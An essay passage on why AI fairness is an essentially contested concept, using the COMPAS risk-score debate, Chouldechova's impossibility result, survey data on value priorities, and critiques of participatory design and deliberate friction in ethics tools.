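In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) explained why some disputes of this kind never end. He began with the example of a picture. If two people disagree about whether it is painted in oils or tempera, they agree about what the words mean and can examine the paint. If they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they may agree on every fact about it and still disagree about how to use the term.

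He then imagined a championship in a game like skittles. One team relies on the speed of its bowling, while others rely on direction, swerve or spin. There are no points, judges or final match, and the champions are the team that plays best. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest crowd, but the other teams' supporters don't accept that this makes it the champion. They keep trying to convert people because they believe their own team plays better.

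According to Gallie, a concept of this kind expresses approval of an achievement that has several parts. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders, and new circumstances can change what counts as the achievement. People who use the concept also know that others contest their use, and they have some understanding of the others' criteria.

Gallie's examples included art and democracy, but fairness also fits the description well. To call a loan model fair is to praise it. Its fairness might include accurate predictions, equal chances for people who would repay, and some allowance for past discrimination. A bank may put accuracy first, while a campaign group may care most about making allowance for past discrimination. If the bank starts using phone records to predict repayment, both may have to reconsider what fairness requires. A requirement that a web page load within two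 seconds has none of this complexity, and anyone can check it by timing the page.

An obvious objection is that the two sides are using one word for two different things. Gallie replied that the teams are competing for the same championship if they all developed their styles by imitating an original team they all admire, even though each admires different features of its play. Rival ideas of fairness less clearly have a common model like this. Statisticians have given the rival measures separate names, such as demographic parity and equal opportunity. This prevents some confusion but doesn't end the dispute, because the bank has to make one decision about each applicant and the two sides still disagree about what it owes them.

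Gallie thought that respectable arguments and evidence could support each side of a dispute over such a concept, although no argument could finally settle it. He did not conclude that every use of the concept is equally good. A bank that has never compared its results for men and women therefore can't excuse itself by saying that fairness is contested.

### What agreement on principles leaves open

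Published AI principles can make people seem to agree more than they do. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) counted at least 84 initiatives that had issued high-level principles or values. Many had converged on principles like those of medical ethics, but he warned against celebrating this convergence. People with incompatible demands can all endorse the principle that AI should be fair or respect human dignity, and their disagreement appears only when somebody turns the principle into a requirement.

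Wide support for a principle does not justify the requirements that a company derives from it. A bank might start with "be fair", interpret this as similar approval rates for creditworthy men and women, and then allow a gap of at most two percentage points. Each step adds a judgement that the people who endorsed the principle never made. Mittelstadt argues that each step therefore needs its own justification.

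He also contrasts AI with medicine. Doctors and patients may disagree about what health is, but at some level they both aim to promote the patient's health, and professional ethics gives the patient's interests initial priority. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. A court that buys software to assess defendants, the company that sells it, the defendants and their possible victims all want different things, and the developer's main legal duties are to the company. Mittelstadt may make medicine sound more harmonious than it is, since, as he acknowledges, hospitals also have budgets. But the contrast helps to explain why usability testing works so well for a text editor, where everyone involved agrees that the writer's interests come first.

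### Two equalities out of three

The best-known example of a conflict between measures of fairness is COMPAS, a commercial product that gives American courts a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of those rated high-risk in each group went on to reoffend.

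Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, and why the two findings were connected. Her argument uses four quantities for each group:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- Precision is the share of people the software flags as high-risk who reoffend.
- The true positive rate is the share of people who reoffend whom the software flags.
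- The false positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend whom it flags anyway.

The first three determine the fourth:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and precision and the true positive rate are both 0.8 for each group. Half of group A reoffend, compared with a fifth of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
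|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged as high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged as high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The formula gives the same results: 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. Someone in group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as someone in group B who would not reoffend. As long as the base rates differ and some high-risk ratings are wrong, no programmer can remove this gap without giving up one of the other two equalities.

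The court could accept the gap, or it could reduce group A's false positive rate to 5 per cent while keeping precision at 80 per cent for both groups, for instance by randomly ignoring three in every four warnings about group A. But the court would then flag only 100 of the 500 people in group A who reoffend, or 20 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in group B.

The remaining option is to equalise the false positive and true positive rates and let precision differ. Raising group B's false positive rate to 20 per cent would do this, but it would also flag another 120 people who would not reoffend, which hardly anyone would call an improvement. The court might instead be able to lower group A's false positive rate to 5 per cent if it had better information about that group. A high-risk rating would then be right 94 per cent of the time for group A and 80 per cent for group B, so a judge who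 treated the two ratings alike would be making a mistake.

Different people have good reasons to care about different rates. A defendant who would not reoffend cares most about the false positive rate. Someone who lives near people in group A may worry more about the reoffenders the software misses. A judge may want "high-risk" to mean the same thing for everyone. A think-aloud test could show whether judges confuse these rates, but no usability test can determine which equality the court should give up. Even a judge who understands the display perfectly still has to make that choice, unless the software's developer has already made it.

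The conflict is smaller in Chouldechova's data, but still substantial. Among 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years. If precision and the true positive rate were the same for both groups, these base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The base rates can also be disputed, because recorded reoffending depends partly on whom the police watch and arrest.

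How the court uses the score also matters. Chouldechova analysed the case where a high-risk rating leads to a harsher penalty, but some programmes use such ratings to decide who gets extra support. A false positive then gives someone help they didn't need, and a gap in false positive rates between the groups may matter much less or even favour the group with the higher rate. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

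### Practitioners' priorities and the public's

If calculation can't settle such choices, a company might leave them to the practitioners who build its models, whose priorities differ from the public's. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed 743 people who matched the US census on characteristics such as age, race and income, 755 online crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners. After removing people who failed more than one attention check, they analysed the answers of 516, 607 and 140 respectively.

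Respondents first chose the five most important of 12 values. In the representative sample, 76 per cent chose safety, and more than 60 per cent chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

Respondents also rated separately how important each of seven values was for particular systems, such as one that predicts whether loan applicants will repay. Practitioners gave lower ratings on average than other respondents. Their ratings were still significantly lower for five of the seven values, including fairness, after adjusting for differences such as age, gender and politics. Yet practitioners picked fairness more often than other respondents did when they had to choose between values.

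The researchers then asked which of two conflicting values developers should put first. The representative sample was almost evenly split between fairness and performance. Practitioners leaned more towards fairness, but the difference was not statistically significant after the same adjustments. Politics seems to explain some of the difference. About 52 per cent of the practitioners described themselves as liberal-leaning, compared with 26 per cent of the representative sample, and liberal-leaning respondents were more likely to prioritise fairness. People who reported experiencing discrimination were no more likely than others to do so.

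The practitioner sample is the weakest part of the study, because the researchers recruited 156 of the 175 practitioners through an open call on Twitter, which probably attracted people interested in the subject. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study of people who build AI agents, points out that the survey reveals little about how respondents reasoned. They may have meant different things by "fairness", as Gallie would expect.

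Even so, these results are awkward for anyone who designs an ethics tool only with its users. Forty-eight practitioners can make a checklist clear and realistic, but they may also build their own priorities into it. The results are also awkward for some advocates of wider participation, who may expect the public to demand more fairness than engineers do. A representative group might ask a team to spend less time on fairness and more on safety and accuracy.

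### Requirements that people also dispute

A usability specialist could reply that people dispute ordinary requirements too. Sales staff want expenses software that lets them file a claim in a minute, while accountants want it to require a receipt first. Designers settle such conflicts whenever they decide whose needs the interface puts first. If usability testing is still useful despite these conflicts, it is unclear why disputes about fairness would make it pointless.

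This reply is largely right, and it rules out a simple division between neutral requirements and contested values. Testing works for the expenses software because someone decides what the software is for, and the people who have to use it mostly accept that person's right to decide. The Scandinavian unions did not accept that employers had this right over planning systems. The difference therefore depends on who has to live with the decision and whether they accept the decision-maker's authority. A bank can decide both how its staff claim expenses and how its loan model treats applicants, but the applicants have not agreed that whatever the bank chooses is fair.

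People widely agree on many ethical demands. Hardly anyone defends leaking patients' records or inventing test results. In Jakesch and colleagues' survey, all three groups put safety before both autonomy and transparency, and most respondents put privacy before performance or fairness. For demands like these, a designer can treat the goal as settled and test whether the tool helps people reach it, for example by measuring how often engineers notice that a program saves passwords in a log. Many ethical failures are probably oversights of this sort, so the usual methods of usability testing could still do a lot of good.

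This reply defeats the fourth step of the argument wherever people really do agree. But it doesn't remove the need to check that the tool protects the people it is for, because an engineer may like a password checker that misses half the passwords. People may also agree less once they have to live with the consequences of what they endorsed. The survey's respondents gave up accuracy in an imaginary system, where they had nothing to lose, and might answer differently about a test for their own child's illness.

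Jakesch and colleagues considered whether a product team could cite such a majority to justify putting privacy first, and concluded that consensus alone may not be enough. They suggested that guidelines could ask practitioners to justify a choice that goes against a common preference. This is a sensible use of opinion research because it requires the team to give reasons without assuming the majority is right.

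### Designing for lasting disagreement

Participatory design handles disputed values better than usability testing does, because it never depended on everyone sharing a goal. Its founders expected workers and managers to have conflicting interests, and some of their successors design for disagreements that they don't expect to end. *Participatory design and "democratizing innovation"* (Björgvinsson, Ehn and Hillgren, 2010) draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argues that a healthy democracy needs continuing conflict. Her "agonistic" approach aims to turn enemies into adversaries, who oppose each other passionately but accept each other as legitimate. The paper treats the early union projects as an example.

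They tried the approach in Malmö, a Swedish city with sharp divisions between its neighbourhoods. One of their partners was RGRA, a hip-hop organisation of young people from immigrant families, who wanted more of a presence in the city. RGRA, researchers, a technology company and a bus operator tested a service that let passengers download the group's music to their phones on the bus.

The bus operator, Veolia, belonged to an international company that was helping to build transport infrastructure in East Jerusalem, and RGRA's members disagreed about whether to work with Veolia. They went ahead because the project offered money and useful contacts, but insisted that their logo never appear next to Veolia's in press material. A usability test of the service would have measured how quickly a passenger could download a song, but would not have revealed this dispute.

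The researchers later wondered whether they had been too keen on consensus and whether they should have helped the group confront Veolia about its work in the Middle East. Their doubt seems justified, because the condition about logos let RGRA's members express their objection but did not change Veolia's conduct. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes this as a general danger in participatory design, where pushing for harmony can silence important disagreements. It adds that merely inviting tensions does not guarantee a better design and can become tokenism.

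DiSalvo's *Adversarial Design* describes design meant to challenge people's beliefs and values, as distinct from work that only tries to make government run better, such as redesigning ballots. His earlier *Design, Democracy and Agonistic Pluralism* bases a similar contrast on Mouffe's distinction between "politics", roughly the institutions and procedures of government, and "the political", the conflict that underlies them. For example, simplifying the form for appealing against a risk score improves a procedure, while publishing a map of the neighbourhoods where the score flags the most people may start an argument about whether courts should use it at all.

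Usability testing needs a goal before it can begin, but a participatory project can start with a dispute about goals. The comparison between an ethics tool and other software may therefore hold for participatory design even if it fails for usability testing. Whether a participatory project helps people affected by AI depends on how much they get to decide.

### Who is invited and who decides

In the union projects, it was fairly clear who had a conflict with management, and the workers had an organisation to represent them. People who are refused loans because of a model are scattered across a country, and many will never know that a model was involved. The team building the system therefore usually has to decide whom to invite.

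*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examines 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods and draws on interviews with 12 of the people who wrote them. It places participation on a scale from consulting people, through including and collaborating with them, to letting them own the project. Most of the projects were near the consulting end.

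| What happened | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| The same participants took part more than once | 18 |
| Participants helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants could influence the model, such as its inputs, objective or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 |

All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them discuss the model and its thresholds, where the choice between Chouldechova's three equalities is usually made. A defendant might therefore help choose the wording that explains a risk score but have no say in how many people the court is willing to flag wrongly.

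The zero is partly a result of how the researchers selected the papers. If participants reject AI at the first meeting, the project is unlikely to produce a paper about designing an AI system. But the interviews suggest that the limits are real. One interviewee from industry said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". Interviewees also said their organisations often let them discuss how to deploy AI, but not whether to.

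The same person argued that two hours was better than nothing, and also that people can't attend every decision because they have lives to live. Two hours with defendants could teach the developers that a missed bus often looks like a failure to appear in court. But brief participation can do harm if it makes a decision look more legitimate than it is. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They warn that the workshops some cities require before granting planning permission can become performances in which experts ignore what people tell them.

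Sloane and colleagues distinguish three kinds of participation. People participate through work when they label images or correct a system's mistakes, often without pay or even knowing it. They participate through consultation when a company asks for their views during a short project. Participation as justice means a long partnership that benefits everyone. Such a partnership takes time and money in each new place, whereas companies want to sell the same model everywhere without spending either. Sloane and colleagues suspect that most participation is consultation. Their paper is a short critique that relies on examples, but Delgado and colleagues' figures support this suspicion.

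Companies can also gain from participation without giving anyone more power. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), large American corporations adopted participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to improve their products and save time and money. Consumers saw some benefits, but the people who took part didn't necessarily. Similarly, a bank could invite applicants to test its explanations of refused loans, and the explanations might become much clearer while the bank went on refusing the same people.

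### What an agreement in a workshop justifies

Suppose a court avoids these faults. It invites defendants, victims of crime and local residents, gives them plenty of time and good explanations, and lets them choose which equality to give up. Even if they agree, it is not obvious that their agreement justifies the court's use of the software on anyone else.

If the public is evenly split between fairness and performance, as Jakesch and colleagues' respondents nearly were, two workshops of 11 randomly chosen people would, by chance, vote for opposite policies half the time. Asking more people would give a more accurate picture of opinion, but it wouldn't remove the split. Usability testing rarely has this problem. If five users in a row miss the same button, the next user will probably miss it too.

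A larger problem is authority. When a union signed an agreement about a new computer system, its members were bound by it because they had joined the union and could vote out its leaders. Nobody elects the 11 people in a workshop, so even if discussion made their decision wiser, a defendant who gets a high-risk rating next year can reasonably ask what right they had to decide on his behalf.

A workshop can still be useful if the organisers don't treat its conclusion as a verdict. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) argues that disagreement helps people know more, and that developers should preserve and communicate it. The organisers could therefore report which options people rejected and why, who would lose under each, and where the minority was unconvinced. An elected legislature, or a court that must answer to one, could then make the decision in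 public and change it later.

A legitimate authority can still make a wrong decision, so people need a way to challenge it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) contrasts collaborative efforts to build consensus with "contestability", which gives people structured ways to dispute what a system does. Unlike a workshop, an appeal doesn't require affected people to wait for an invitation. But defendants need to know that the software affected their case, and many can't afford a lawyer to argue about false positive rates. Participation before the decision and appeals after it protect people at different times, so neither is a good substitute for the other.

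Given these tests, participatory design has a smaller but still important role. It can reveal what is at stake, and it can give people real power if an institution agrees to share it. Without that power, a workshop with affected people is closer to market research than to the union projects.

### When a tool should slow people down

Deliberate friction is another way to make room for disagreement. Friction here means anything that takes extra time or effort, such as a question users must answer before continuing. *Drag or Traction* (2026) describes how researchers in human-computer interaction moved from treating friction only as a nuisance to recognising that it can be useful. One example is the "microboundary", a small obstacle that makes people pause and pay attention to what they are doing.

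Some designers of ethics tools deliberately add friction to encourage reflection. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition* (2026) argues that many existing tools reduce mental effort so much that they suppress the reflection that difficult problems need. Its toolkit uses open-ended prompts and materials that discourage people from settling on an answer too soon. The designers who tried it found the friction productive, but their sessions had time set aside for reflection. The paper acknowledges that friction may work less well in an ordinary commercial sprint, or for people whose professions value speed and technical precision.

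A good tool should therefore make installation, calculation and record-keeping as easy as possible, and ask for effort only where someone has to exercise judgement. Spending a day installing a fairness library doesn't make anyone think harder about women who can't get a loan. At the bank, software could calculate every rate automatically, then require the team to write down which equality it was giving up, who would lose by that, and why this was acceptable. Answering those questions might take an hour, and a usability specialist who reduced them to a drop-down menu would defeat their purpose.

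The case for such a delay is strongest when a mistake would mainly harm other people and be hard to reverse. A developer may reasonably risk losing an afternoon of her own work by rushing, but a defendant who spends months in jail because of a false positive has no say in how quickly the developer worked. For a streaming service's film recommendations, the same delay would probably waste everyone's time.

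Designers also have to decide how much control to give users. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026) describes BizChat, an AI tool for writing business plans, which asked small-business owners detailed questions before producing anything, and some owners welcomed this. The researchers recognised that deciding where to slow people down is an exercise of power. They suggested letting users choose between a quick draft and deeper reflection, but saw a risk that users would always choose speed. Skipping questions about a business plan mostly affects the owner, whereas engineers who skip every difficult question in an ethics tool can harm other people, so there is a better argument for making some of those questions compulsory.

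People also need to know why a tool is slowing them down. *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (2026), a study of an AI sketching tool that deliberately produced rough pictures, found that users can easily mistake unexplained friction for a system error. An engineer who thinks a fairness review is broken will look for a way round it. The review's questions should probably appear only when the model, its data or its purpose changes, so that people keep reading them.

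Friction is also of little use to people who can't act on what they discover, like the European city's team. A tool that makes an engineer stop should also give her someone to take the problem to.

Researchers could test deliberate friction by adding the compulsory questions to the fairness reviews of some teams, chosen at random, and asking rejected applicants to judge how well each team explained its choices. The applicants might still disagree about whether a model was fair, but the researchers would learn whether the extra hour had led teams to give better reasons or had just made the forms longer. They would not learn this by asking users whether they enjoyed the friction.
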